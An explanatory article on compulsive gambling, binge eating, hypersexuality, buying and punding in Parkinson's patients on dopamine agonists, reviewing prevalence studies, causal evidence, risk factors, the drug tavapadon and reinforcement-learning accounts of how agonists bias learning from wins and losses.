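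Compulsive buyers, who are more often women, buy things they do not need and may run into debt. Binge eaters eat far more than hunger requires. They may welcome the extra weight at first, because many patients lost weight before their diagnosis. Less than a week after stopping an agonist, one of Claassen and colleagues' patients reported, "I no longer feel compelled to snack every free moment of the day." The patient had also been thinking constantly about food and whether the refrigerator was full enough. The patient described wanting food but did not mention it tasting better.

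Some compulsions are much stranger. Scanferla and Djamshidian mention patients who recklessly gave money away and others who began using crack cocaine compulsively after starting an agonist. Police arrested one man on ropinirole for maiming and killing dozens of cats. He stopped once he was off the drug. Another patient, on rising doses of pramipexole, adopted cats and then felt a distressing and confusing urge to kill them that the patient could not control. The four common behaviours can end in divorce, bankruptcy, prison or attempted suicide.

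Which compulsion a patient develops depends partly on what is available. In *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a study from southern Brazil, Carvalho Neto, Soares and colleagues (2026) found symptoms of compulsive behaviour in 42 patients. Half of them binged on food and only one gambled. The researchers point out that people in the region have had little access to legal gambling.

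### How many patients develop a compulsion

The largest study, DOMINION, was published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010 and covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the study had support from a drug manufacturer, and researchers interviewed randomly selected patients attending scheduled appointments about their current behaviour. They found at least one of the four main disorders in 13.6 per cent of all patients. The figure was 17.1 per cent for patients on an agonist and 6.9 per cent for the rest, according to Penn Medicine, the lead author's institution.

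MDedge, a medical news service, reported a breakdown by behaviour that Weintraub had presented at a conference. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of having the disorder on an agonist divided by the odds without one.

| Disorder | On an agonist | Not on an agonist | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Hypersexuality | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
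| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |

The published study reported a higher rate of gambling, 5 per cent of all patients, probably because it added a milder category of problem gambling. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020), a smaller study in Luxembourg, reports almost the same totals as DOMINION, with compulsions in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 other patients.

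DOMINION assessed each patient only once, so it could not count compulsions that had already stopped or had not yet begun. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018), by a French team, followed 411 people from eight hospitals who had had the disease for five years or less when they were recruited. Specialists interviewed them every year for up to five years. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, 94 developed one.

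That is 31 per cent, but Corvol and colleagues report a five-year cumulative incidence of 46 per cent. The figures differ because patients stayed in the study for only 3.3 years on average. A patient who leaves after two years without a compulsion might still develop one later, so the higher figure estimates the share of patients who would have developed one if everyone had stayed for five years.

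Over five years, an estimated 52 per cent of patients who had ever taken an agonist developed an impulse control disorder, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) gives the yearly rates as 119 and 26 new cases per 1,000 people, and lists pramipexole and ropinirole as the drugs with the highest risk. Levodopa was not strongly linked to these disorders. The estimate for people who never took an agonist is uncertain because only four of the 94 new cases came from that group, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. The true five-year figure for that group could plausibly be between 5 and 30 per cent.

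### Why the estimates differ so much

DOMINION's 14 per cent and the French 46 per cent answer different questions. DOMINION measured how many patients had a compulsion at the time, and the French figure is the chance that a patient without one will develop one within five years. Because compulsions come and go, more people have one at some point than have one on any given day. In the French cohort itself, 33 per cent had a compulsion at the five-year mark. (The 14 per cent is also easy to misread. Claassen and colleagues give it as the rate among agonist users, which was in fact 17 per cent.)

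This still leaves 33 per cent in France against 14 per cent in North America. The French cohort's unusually high agonist use explains little of this gap. In that cohort, 87 per cent of patients took an agonist at some point, while DOMINION's figures imply that about two-thirds of its patients were on one. If 87 per cent had been on one, DOMINION's overall rate would have risen only to about 16 per cent. The French patients were also fairly young, with an average age of 62, and the Academy warns that this may have inflated the rate.

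Much of the remaining variation comes from what researchers count and how they check it. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found a disorder in 4 per cent of 217 patients at one Shanghai hospital, where each possible case had a second interview with a specialist. *Clinical characteristics of impulse control and related disorders* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017) found a rate of 31 per cent among 142 patients at another hospital in the city. This study relied on a questionnaire and also counted overuse of medication and punding (long, repetitive activities such as sorting objects), which were the two most common problems.

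A questionnaire can also pick up behaviour unrelated to agonists. Carvalho Neto and colleagues found symptoms in 47 per cent of their 90 patients, including 19 of the 52 who were not taking an agonist. In Italy, the ICARUS study followed about 1,000 patients, and *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* gives its rates over two years as 26.5 to 29.3 per cent. Those rates include excessive hobbies, punding and aimless wandering.

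Shame and poor insight, however, lead to undercounting. Eisinger, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues (2019), in *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, cite a study in which doctors had recognized only a quarter of the affected patients. DOMINION's 17 per cent is therefore a cautious estimate of how many people on agonists have one of the four main compulsions at a given time. The best available estimate of the five-year risk is about 50 per cent, but it comes from a single cohort.

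### Evidence that the drugs are the cause

Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to compulsions anyway, so a higher rate among agonist users does not prove that the drugs are responsible. In the French cohort, the compulsions at least began after the study started, but nearly three-quarters of the patients had already taken an agonist in the year before. The study therefore shows that compulsions appeared during treatment, but it cannot show how soon they follow a first dose.

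Dose and duration provide better evidence. In *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, an earlier analysis of the same cohort, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) considered both together. A patient whose average daily dose of an agonist was one standard deviation higher had 1.35 times the odds of a compulsion, and one who had taken it for one standard deviation longer had 1.71 times the odds. They found nothing comparable for levodopa. However, Eisinger and colleagues list several studies in which compulsions increased with the dose of levodopa but not with the dose of agonist, and a few that found no link with either drug.

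Stopping the drug often helps, though not always quickly. The French researchers followed 30 patients with compulsions who stopped taking their agonist, and half no longer had compulsions after a year. Reducing the dose was much less effective. Compulsions remained common among patients who had cut their dose by more than half, whereas patients who had stopped no longer differed significantly from those who had never taken an agonist. However, so few patients stopped that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

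Wirth, Goetsch, Corvol and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, report that 54 per cent of 78 patients with compulsions still had one after an average of 4.4 years. Doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19 per cent of these patients and to cut the dose by more than half in another 13 per cent, so the result mainly shows what happens when people with compulsions go on taking the drug.

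Comparing the same person on and off an agonist avoids the problem that agonist users differ from other patients. Stephanie's compulsions began on one agonist, ended when she stopped it, and began again on another. Claassen and his colleagues tested risk-taking with a game in which each puff of air into a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts. Patients with active compulsions pumped more air into the balloon when they were on their agonist. After 24 hours without it, they behaved like patients who had never had a compulsion.

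### People without Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease might itself cause compulsions, and some patients had them before they took any dopamine drug. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease, and found impulse control disorders in 12.7 per cent of the patients and 1.6 per cent of the others. That comparison cannot show whether the disease or its treatment was responsible. Studying people who take agonists for other conditions makes it possible to separate the two.

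Many people who take dopamine agonists have restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that is worst at rest. Claassen and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which about 17 per cent of such patients had compulsions on dopamine drugs, the same as the DOMINION figure for agonist users. Eisinger and colleagues cite another study that found a lower rate in restless legs than in Parkinson's, and conclude that Parkinson's itself makes people more susceptible. That may be right, but doctors usually prescribe much smaller doses for restless legs, which could also explain the difference.

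Agonists also treat certain tumours of the pituitary gland, because dopamine suppresses the hormone prolactin, which these tumours release in excess. Researchers have found compulsions in patients taking them for this reason too, although estimates of how many are affected vary widely.

Aripiprazole is a useful comparison because it is an antipsychotic, not a Parkinson's drug, and stimulates some dopamine receptors only partially. An analysis of side-effect reports in the United States included aripiprazole and the six dopamine agonists sold there. For each drug, the researchers calculated the share of reports that concerned impulse control and divided it by the share for all other drugs. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research, this ratio was 278 for the agonists together, 456 for pramipexole and 153 for ropinirole. Aripiprazole had a weaker association.

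These ratios do not measure how often the drugs cause compulsions. Doctors report the side effects they have learned to look for, and by then they were looking for gambling in patients on pramipexole. A drug can also have a high ratio because it causes few other problems that people report. Still, publicity about Parkinson's patients does not easily explain why the same behaviours were reported in patients taking an antipsychotic.

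Eisinger and colleagues doubt that dopamine drugs are the only cause. They cite a Danish study in which medication, age, sex, smoking, depression and personality together explained at most 31 per cent of the variation in compulsive behaviour, and smoking was a better predictor than taking an agonist. This shows that the drugs are not the only cause, but it is not evidence that they have no effect. When most people in a study take agonists, agonist use cannot explain much of the difference between them, however strong its effect. Remission after stopping, relapse on a new agonist and cases in people without Parkinson's would be hard to explain if the drugs did not contribute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has ordered the makers of some agonists to describe the risk more fully on their labels, but Pink Sheet's *Dopamine Agonists* reports that the agency declined to require a boxed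 warning, its most prominent kind.

### Why some patients are spared

At any one time, most people taking an agonist have no compulsion. Wirth and colleagues' study can help explain why, because all its patients had taken substantial doses for more than a year. Forty-two per cent of the patients with compulsions had a psychiatric disorder, compared with 12 per cent of those without compulsions. But 21 per cent of the initially unaffected group developed a compulsion during the study, so some patients who seem resistant have not been affected yet.

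Younger patients are at greater risk in most studies. They are also more likely to receive agonists, but in DOMINION the effect of age remained after the researchers adjusted for agonist use. In Luxembourg, age at diagnosis made only a minor difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether men are more likely than women to develop compulsions. In an Italian study, 32.5 per cent of men and 21.7 per cent of women had compulsions, whereas in DOMINION men made up 64 per cent of both the affected and the unaffected patients. A patient's sex seems to affect which compulsion they develop more than whether they develop one.

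A history of addiction is a more consistent warning sign. Patients taking dopamine drugs are more likely to gamble compulsively if they or their relatives have had problems with gambling, alcohol or drugs. DOMINION found higher rates among smokers and people with a family history of gambling problems. In the Spanish study, affected patients were more likely to have a history of impulse control disorders and to have had an impulsive personality before they became ill. Carvalho Neto and colleagues found no risk factor except agonist use, but their sample was small and excluded anyone with a history of drug or alcohol dependence.

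*Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a review by Heim and Djamshidian (2025), also lists novelty seeking, a taste for new and exciting experiences, as a risk factor. Claassen and colleagues advise caution about such findings because researchers usually ask about personality after the compulsion has begun. Patients who have started gambling compulsively may well remember themselves as having been more reckless than they were.

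In Garrett and Bazaco's case-control study, people with an impulse control disorder had 12 times the odds of an earlier mental health diagnosis, but only 2.3 times the odds of having taken an agonist. The first figure may be high partly because clinicians are more likely to ask people already under psychiatric care about gambling and record their answers.

Genes probably contribute, but the evidence is preliminary. Researchers have reported a tentative association with OPRM1, a gene for an opioid receptor, and have combined genetic and clinical information to predict new cases. Doctors cannot use any of these factors to assure a particular patient that an agonist is safe.

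### Tavapadon

If some patients are vulnerable and doctors cannot reliably identify them, a safer drug would be more useful than better screening. Pramipexole and ropinirole act mainly on D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, which are plentiful in the brain's reward pathways. Many researchers attribute the compulsions to these receptors. Tavapadon, which AbbVie sells as Juvmo, acts instead on D1 and D5 receptors, which belong to the other of the two dopamine receptor families. It is a partial agonist, so it activates them less than fully. The FDA approved it on 28 September 2026 (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*).

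Few patients in the tavapadon trials developed compulsions. TEMPO-1 gave 529 people with early Parkinson's 5 mg, 15 mg or a placebo for 27 weeks. Impulse control disorders occurred in 1.1 per cent of those on 5 mg and 0.6 per cent of those on 15 mg, according to Parkinson's News Today's *AAN 2025*. Scores on a questionnaire about compulsive behaviour changed by similar amounts in all three groups, Medthority reports. In TEMPO-2, which had 304 patients, the rate was 1.3 per cent on tavapadon, according to Healio (2025), and zero on placebo, according to Practical Neurology's *Tavapadon for Early Parkinson Disease Shows Improvements in Motor and Daily Function*. These percentages amount to about five people across the two trials. A third trial added tavapadon to levodopa in patients whose doses were wearing off. *Tavapadon as Adjunctive Treatment for Parkinson Disease* (2026) does not list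 compulsions among the side effects that affected at least 5 per cent of them.

At the yearly rate in the French cohort, about 6 per cent of people on older agonists would develop a compulsion in 27 weeks. Tavapadon's 1 per cent is much lower, but the comparison is weak. The French specialists interviewed every patient about compulsions, while the tavapadon percentages are based on recorded side effects, which may miss behaviour that patients hide. In TEMPO-2, 24 per cent of patients on tavapadon also dropped out because of side effects, compared with 4 per cent on placebo. Most of the tavapadon patients who dropped out did so while the dose was still rising, so they had less time to develop a compulsion.

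ICER notes that compulsions on older agonists build up over several years, so a six-month trial could miss a later rise or a lasting advantage. The TEMPO-4 study has followed patients for more than a year but has no comparison group. None of the three placebo-controlled trials compared tavapadon with an older agonist, and tavapadon's label still warns of compulsive gambling and shopping. A direct comparison lasting several years would show whether tavapadon is safer and would also test whether D2 and D3 receptors cause the compulsions.

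## How dopamine agonists distort learning from wins and losses

According to the dopamine overdose hypothesis, compulsions arise because Parkinson's damages the dopamine system unevenly. The dorsal striatum loses its dopamine early, while the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens and helps people learn what is worth pursuing, keeps its supply longer. A dose strong enough for the dorsal striatum therefore overstimulates the ventral striatum.

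### Evidence for an overdose

The hypothesis arose from experiments, several of them described in *Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, in which medication improved one mental ability and harmed another. In one, patients learned which of two options usually won, and then the experimenters swapped the two. Patients on medication had trouble adjusting, whereas those who had stopped taking levodopa adjusted normally. A second team found the same problem, but also that medication made patients better at switching between tasks. In a betting game, levodopa made patients more impulsive and less willing to wait, and the effect disappeared when the same patients stopped taking it. If Parkinson's patients had too little dopamine everywhere, medication should not have made them worse at anything.

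Brain scans and post-mortem examinations also suggest that the two regions differ. Schonberg (2010) scanned patients during a learning task and found normal prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum but weak ones in part of the dorsal striatum. The scans measured blood oxygen, which is only an indirect guide to dopamine. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe a post-mortem study in which the nucleus accumbens had less of the protein damage typical of Parkinson's in patients who had had compulsions than in other patients. The dorsal striatum was badly damaged in both groups. These results fit the overdose hypothesis, on which a standard dose should most overstimulate the patients with the healthiest reward circuits.

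Too much stimulation should also impair learning in people without Parkinson's, and *Pramipexole Impairs Stimulus-Response Learning in Healthy Young Adults* (2016) reports that it does. The researchers chose young volunteers because their dopamine levels were presumably close to ideal, so any extra stimulation would be too much.

*Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the disease itself could make patients more susceptible to compulsions, as the comparison with restless legs syndrome suggests. One possible reason is that patients lose dopamine transporters as their neurons die. With fewer transporters to clear dopamine away, each dose of medication produces a higher and sharper peak. Several scanning studies have found fewer transporters in the ventral striatum of patients with compulsions. If this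 explanation is right, damage to the reward circuits makes compulsions more likely, which is the reverse of what the overdose hypothesis implies. Fleury and colleagues suggest that both processes occur, perhaps at different stages of the disease. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because compulsions would be consistent with either a healthy or a damaged ventral striatum.

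*Dopamine agonist treatment increases sensitivity to gamble outcomes in the hippocampus* (2020) followed newly diagnosed patients through their first weeks on an agonist. Before treatment, their brains responded weakly to rewards. The drug strengthened the response in only some of the regions involved, most of all in and around the hippocampus, which is better known for its role in memory. The effect was largest in patients on low doses. The researchers called the results "partially consistent" with an overdose, but that seems to overstate the support for it.

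### How constant stimulation can mask a loss

A dopamine overdose in the ventral striatum could distort learning in several ways, and the most detailed proposal depends on which receptors are stimulated. The dopamine made from levodopa stimulates both families of dopamine receptors, whereas pramipexole and ropinirole, according to Eisinger and colleagues, bind more readily to D3 receptors than to D1 or D2. Because D3 receptors are concentrated in the ventral striatum, this preference may explain why agonists cause more compulsions than levodopa does.

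*A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility* (2026) describes two pathways in the striatum, a Go pathway that promotes actions and a NoGo pathway that suppresses them. An unexpected reward produces a burst of dopamine, which acts on D1 receptors and strengthens the Go connections for the action the person just took. Dopamine normally restrains the NoGo cells through their D2 receptors, so when an unexpected loss causes a dip in dopamine, these cells become more active and their connections strengthen. The person is then less likely to repeat the action.

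When a gambler taking a dopamine agonist loses, the dopamine neurons pause and natural dopamine falls, but the drug keeps stimulating the D2 receptors. The NoGo cells therefore stay inhibited, and the loss has less effect on what the gambler does next. The gambler can still learn from a win, because the D1 receptors can still respond to a burst of dopamine. The drug can therefore bias learning toward wins, even though its action doesn't depend on whether the gambler wins or loses.

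Eisinger and colleagues found little evidence that blocking D2 and D3 receptors relieves compulsions, although it should if overstimulation of those receptors is the cause. They mention a patient whose gambling became worse on aripiprazole, but that drug is a poor test because it partly stimulates the receptors as well as blocking them.

Scans of the receptors are also ambiguous. Fleury and colleagues cite a study in which a tracer that binds preferentially to D3 receptors showed 20 per cent less binding in patients with compulsions than in other patients. Either the patients with compulsions had fewer receptors, or their own dopamine was occupying more of them. The post-mortem study found fewer D3 receptors in the nucleus accumbens, which favours the first explanation. But the brain can remove receptors in response to years of overstimulation, so the shortage could be a result of the medication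 rather than a reason some patients are vulnerable to it.

### Learning from good and bad outcomes

In 2004, Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly tested how medication affects learning. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017) describe the task in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease*. Patients saw two Japanese characters, picked one, and then saw the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". The feedback was partly random. In the easiest pair, character A was correct 80 per cent of the time and character B 20 per cent. Two harder pairs were split 70 to 30 and 60 to 40.

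A patient who picks A over B may have learned that A is good or that B is bad. To distinguish these, Frank and colleagues then showed the characters in new pairs without feedback. Choosing A indicated learning from good outcomes, and avoiding B indicated learning from bad ones. Patients on medication chose A more often and avoided B less often than patients off medication. Those off medication also avoided B better than healthy people of the same age. These results are what we would expect from the two pathways if medication favours Go learning and weakens NoGo learning.

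Frank and colleagues did not select patients with compulsions, so their result suggests that medication biases learning in Parkinson's patients generally. In 2010, Valerie Voon and colleagues studied patients who had begun to gamble or shop compulsively. They scanned these patients on and off their agonists and fitted a learning model to their choices. The agonists made these patients learn faster from gains and increased the prediction-error signal in the striatum, as though outcomes had been better than expected.

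If an agonist masks dips in dopamine, gamblers learn normally from wins but too little from losses. If it amplifies the response to gains, as Voon and colleagues found, gamblers may register losses normally but learn too much from wins. Both effects could occur in the same patient, and Frank's results showed changes in both directions.

### A losing bet with a positive value

A simple bet shows how much damage either bias can do. Suppose a gambler wins 1 unit with probability 0.45 and loses 1 unit with probability 0.55, for an average loss of 0.10 units per bet. No later rewards follow the outcome, so the prediction error is the outcome minus the learned value, δ = r − V. Let the learning rate be α₊ after a win and α₋ after a loss.

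A win moves V up by α₊(1 − V), and a loss moves it down by α₋(1 + V). V settles where the average upward movement equals the average downward movement:

0.45 × α₊(1 − V) = 0.55 × α₋(1 + V)

If the two learning rates are equal, they cancel out and V = −0.10, which is the bet's true average value. If losses teach half as fast as gains, the equation becomes 0.45(1 − V) = 0.275(1 + V), and V = 0.175 / 0.725, or about +0.24. Over 100 bets, the gambler loses 10 units on average but has learned to value the bets as if they would gain about 24.

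Only the ratio between the learning rates affects where V settles. Halving α₋ therefore leads to the same false value as doubling α₊, but at a different speed. In the table, V starts at zero, and the last column gives the average number of bets V takes to get halfway to its final value.

| Learner | α₊ | α₋ | V settles at | Bets to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | about 7 |
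| Weakened learning from losses | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.24 | about 9 |
| Strengthened learning from gains | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.24 | about 4 |

Researchers therefore can't use a long-standing gambler's attraction to the bet to work out which learning rate the drug has changed. They have to measure learning from wins and from losses separately, as Frank and Voon both tried to do.

For this bet, V becomes positive if the learner learns only about 18 per cent less from losses than from gains. The bias would have to be stronger for a slot machine with much worse odds. V can never exceed 1, the size of a win, whereas the value of a drug in Redish's model of addiction can grow for ever. Even a learner who ignored every loss would eventually expect the win and stop learning from it.

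### Experiments that failed to find the bias

Grogan and colleagues tried to extend Frank's result but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 18 patients learned a modified version of the task on or off medication, and took the test of new pairs a day later, again on or off. Their final accuracy during learning was 79 per cent on medication and 78 per cent off it. Medication had no significant effect on choosing A or avoiding B, whether patients took it for the learning or for the test. The researchers also found no significant effect in a second experiment without the delay.

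The third experiment copied Frank's procedure exactly, and again medication made no significant difference. This is the most direct challenge to Frank's result, but it was a weak test because many participants hardly learned the task. Frank had excluded anyone who failed to choose A over B more than half the time. The same rule would have removed 8 of the 18 sessions on medication and 6 of the 18 off it. Grogan and colleagues found no effect with or without those sessions.

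Medication did have one effect on memory. Among patients tested off medication the next day, those who had learned off it remembered less than those who had learned on it. Better memory would preserve what patients learned from both wins and losses, so it would not explain why someone gambles.

Other experiments suggest that medication affects how people use what they have learned. Grogan and colleagues describe one in which patients learned off medication and took the test either on or off it. Patients on medication during the test favoured the rewarded options more, although medication had made no difference during learning. In another experiment, patients' choices led to one of two shapes, and the experimenters revealed only after the learning phase that one shape meant winning money and the other losing it. Patients on medication were then better at choosing the most rewarded option and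 worse at avoiding the most punished one. This matches Frank's pattern, even though the patients had received no rewards or punishments while learning.

Suppose instead that the gambler's brain records wins and losses separately, and has correctly learned a strength of 0.45 for wins and 0.55 for losses. The difference is −0.10, so the gambler should decline the bet. If medication halves the weight of losses at the moment of choice, the difference becomes 0.45 − 0.275 = +0.175, and the gambler accepts. The learned values are still correct, so the bet would lose its appeal as soon as the drug wore off.

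*Pavlovian bias in Parkinson's disease* (2020) supports the same conclusion. The researchers told patients in advance which responses would bring rewards, so there was nothing to learn. In two separate groups, more impulsive patients still showed a stronger bias towards reward. The researchers note that someone who spends hours sorting objects is probably not relearning how to sort them each time.

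Impatience could also contribute. A lower discount factor, γ, would make next month's debt matter less compared with a quick win, even in someone who learned equally well from wins and losses. *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model* (2025) examines this by giving pramipexole to healthy mice and to mice with a version of Parkinson's, then offering them a small reward immediately or a larger one later. It attributes impulsive choices to abnormal firing in the striatum.

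### Dopamine release in patients with compulsions

Researchers can estimate dopamine release in a living person with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for D2 and D3 receptors. When neurons release more dopamine, less raclopride binds, and a PET scan shows the fall. In *Increased striatal dopamine release in Parkinsonian patients with pathological gambling* (2009), Steeves and colleagues used this method to scan patients who had taken an agonist, both during gambling and during a control task. Gambling reduced binding in the ventral striatum by 13.9 per cent in the pathological gamblers and by 8.1 per cent in the other patients, so the pathological gamblers probably released more dopamine.

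In *Cue-induced striatal dopamine release in Parkinson's disease-associated impulsive-compulsive behaviours* (2011), O'Sullivan and colleagues scanned 18 patients three times each. Eleven had compulsions, including hypersexuality, binge eating and compulsive buying. According to Scanferla and Djamshidian, these affected patients released more dopamine in the ventral striatum in response to reward-related cues. Incentive sensitization would predict this response and help to explain why a patient might struggle to walk past a betting shop.

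The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. Fleury and colleagues note that the groups were small and that findings differ between types of compulsion, with stronger evidence in patients who overuse levodopa. A raclopride scan also lasts many minutes, far too long to separate the dopamine burst after a win from the dip after a loss, so it can show that gambling releases unusual amounts of dopamine in some patients, but not which of the two learning biases is responsible.

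Functional MRI is faster, but it measures blood oxygen, not dopamine. Tichelaar and colleagues (2023) scanned patients with compulsions during a learning task and found that medication increased both their sensitivity to reward and their brains' value signals. This supports Voon's account more than the idea that medication masks losses. Fleury and colleagues consider the finding exploratory until someone replicates it.

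*Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* (Riba, Krämer and colleagues, 2008) reported the opposite change in healthy volunteers. Pramipexole made them choose riskier lotteries, but their brains responded less to unexpectedly large wins. The team suggested that people on the drug pursue bigger rewards to make up for the weak response. Voon's result may differ because those patients already had compulsions. Another possible explanation is that a modest dose of an agonist acts mainly on the D2 receptors that dopamine neurons use to restrain their own firing.

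### Recording dopamine directly

Surgeons who implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation can sometimes record from the brain while the patient is awake. *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play* describes an experiment in which Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from neurons in the substantia nigra, the part of the midbrain that Parkinson's damages most, while patients played a gambling game. The neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses, but showed no such difference when the outcome was expected. Schultz, Dayan and Montague had described the same pattern in monkeys.

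Researchers can measure dopamine release, as distinct from firing, with a very thin carbon electrode. *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) showed that this was possible in one person during surgery. In 2016 Kishida and another team measured dopamine in 17 Parkinson's patients who were betting on a simulated stock market. The simple prediction error did not explain the results, because dopamine also reflected how much better or worse the patient could have done with a different bet. A win could therefore produce a fall in dopamine if the patient had bet little and missed a larger gain. Human gamblers seem to learn from what might have happened as well as from what did, and the single δ in the betting example leaves this out.

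*Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* extended the method to serotonin in five people, two of whom had Parkinson's. The participants made visual judgments instead of gambling. None of these experiments compared patients who had compulsions on an agonist with patients who took one without developing them. Surgeons also usually operate with patients off their dopamine medication, so the recordings are better evidence about ordinary human learning than about how an agonist distorts it. The most useful recording would show whether dopamine still dips after a loss in a patient on pramipexole, and whether the NoGo cells respond to the dip.

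### Motivation and pleasure

People who gamble compulsively on an agonist could be enjoying gambling more. In *Subjective feelings associated with expectations and rewards during risky decision-making*, Liebenow, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 18 patients with a history of compulsions and 12 without, each on and off medication. Patients chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After about a third of the trials, they rated how they felt about the result.

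The affected patients gambled on 47 per cent of trials off medication and 45 per cent on medication, and the others gambled at almost the same rates. Claassen had found more risk-taking on medication in a balloon game, so the result may depend on the game. The ratings provided no evidence that medication made winning feel especially good to people with compulsions. Liebenow and colleagues estimated how strongly a prediction error influenced each group's feelings. On medication, this weight was 0.35 for the affected patients and 0.45 for the others, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

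Off medication, the expected value of a gamble had about half as much influence on the feelings of affected patients as on those of the others. On medication, its influence was similar in both groups. The drug seemed to restore the link between the affected patients' expectations and their feelings, which one would not expect if it simply made every win thrilling. However, the model predicted the affected patients' ratings poorly, especially off medication.

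Politis, Loane and colleagues (2013), in *Neural response to visual sexual cues in dopamine treatment-linked hypersexuality*, showed sexual images to 12 Parkinson's patients with hypersexuality and 12 without, and measured desire and pleasure separately. The hypersexual patients reported more of both, so this is not a case of wanting without liking. Their desire rose with activity in the ventral striatum and in two cortical regions that help to evaluate rewards. When they were off medication, sexual images reduced activity in parts of the cortex below its resting level. This reduction disappeared on medication, and Politis and colleagues took this to suggest that the drugs remove a form of inhibition. The difference in pleasure was between two groups of people, so it does not show that medication increased pleasure. People who enjoy sexual images more may also be more likely to become hypersexual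 on a drug that strengthens desire.

Later studies of hypersexual patients had conflicting results on the role of medication. *Inhibitory framing in hypersexual patients with Parkinson's disease* (2022), a pilot study of 20 patients, found a stronger brain response to sexual images in those with hypersexuality, but no relevant effect of medication. In *A circuit-based approach to modulate hypersexuality in Parkinson's disease* (2023), patients had to stop a movement on command while looking at erotic images. On medication, hypersexual patients showed more activity than the other patients in regions involved in both motivation and stopping. The researchers concluded that the main problem was strong desire overriding control, rather than poor control.

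The evidence that pleasure contributes to compulsions is better in patients whose mood rises and falls with each dose. Fleury and colleagues cite the only prospective study of these patients, which found that they were more likely than others to develop compulsions or overuse their medication. Euphoria on the drug predicted these problems better than low mood off it did. Pleasure may therefore help some compulsions start, but it does not seem necessary for them to continue. The experiments support changes in learned value and motivation more than a general increase in enjoyment.

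The speed of recovery helps separate those two changes. Stephanie's desires vanished overnight when she stopped taking pramipexole. In the learning model, V changes only when a person experiences new outcomes, so an inflated value could not have disappeared while she slept. The drug must have been strengthening her motivation, or changing how she weighed what she already knew, for as long as she was taking it. But half of the French patients who stopped their agonist still had compulsions a year later, long after the drug had left their bodies. Inflated values could last that long, especially in someone who avoided betting shops and so never had the losses to correct them.

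## Punding and compulsive use of levodopa

Pleasure may help to start some compulsive gambling or shopping, but it is a less likely explanation for punding, in which patients spend hours on activities such as sorting tools or dismantling clocks. Other patients keep taking more of their dopamine medication, a condition known as dopamine dysregulation syndrome. Pleasure, craving and repetition occur together in most addictions but partly separate in these two conditions, which makes it easier to tell what drives the behaviour.

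### Punding

The Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander coined the term "punding" for the compulsive activity he saw in people who injected phenmetrazine, an amphetamine-like stimulant that doctors had prescribed for weight loss. Goldberg (1968) summarizes Rylander's study of 75 users at a forensic clinic in Stockholm. One filed his nails for hours, and another polished his car all night. Others took cars apart or sorted the contents of a handbag. Two-thirds reported forced activity of this kind, and users remembered little of it afterwards. All 75 said that the drug lifted their mood, so these cases cannot show whether punding depends on feeling good.

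In 1994 the neurologist Joseph Friedman described punding in a Parkinson's patient on levodopa, the first such report according to Rajalingam and Fasano's *Punding in Parkinson's Disease* (2023). Men with the condition tend to take apart radios, clocks and engines. According to *Insights into pathophysiology of punding reveal possible treatment strategies* (2010), they arrange and catalogue the parts but rarely put them back together. Women more often tidy, brush their hair or sort through handbags. Punding can look like a hobby. In *True vignettes* (2026), Friedman, Akbar and colleagues collected stories that clinicians recalled about their patients, with some details changed. One 76-year-old told his doctor that he kept busy doing minor repairs for the widows in his building, and the doctor encouraged him. The man's son then rang to complain that his father was dismantling the widows' appliances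 and could not reassemble them, so the family had to buy replacements.

The activity usually develops from something the person already did. *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson's Disease with Punding* (Yoo, Yun and colleagues, 2015) reports punding in 10 of 186 patients at a hospital in Seoul. In eight of the ten, the activity matched a former job or a pastime. A farm worker sorted his tools, a music professor played the piano, and a housewife spent eight hours setting her house in order. In seven patients, punding began within six months of an increase in medication, and it was more severe in patients on higher doses.

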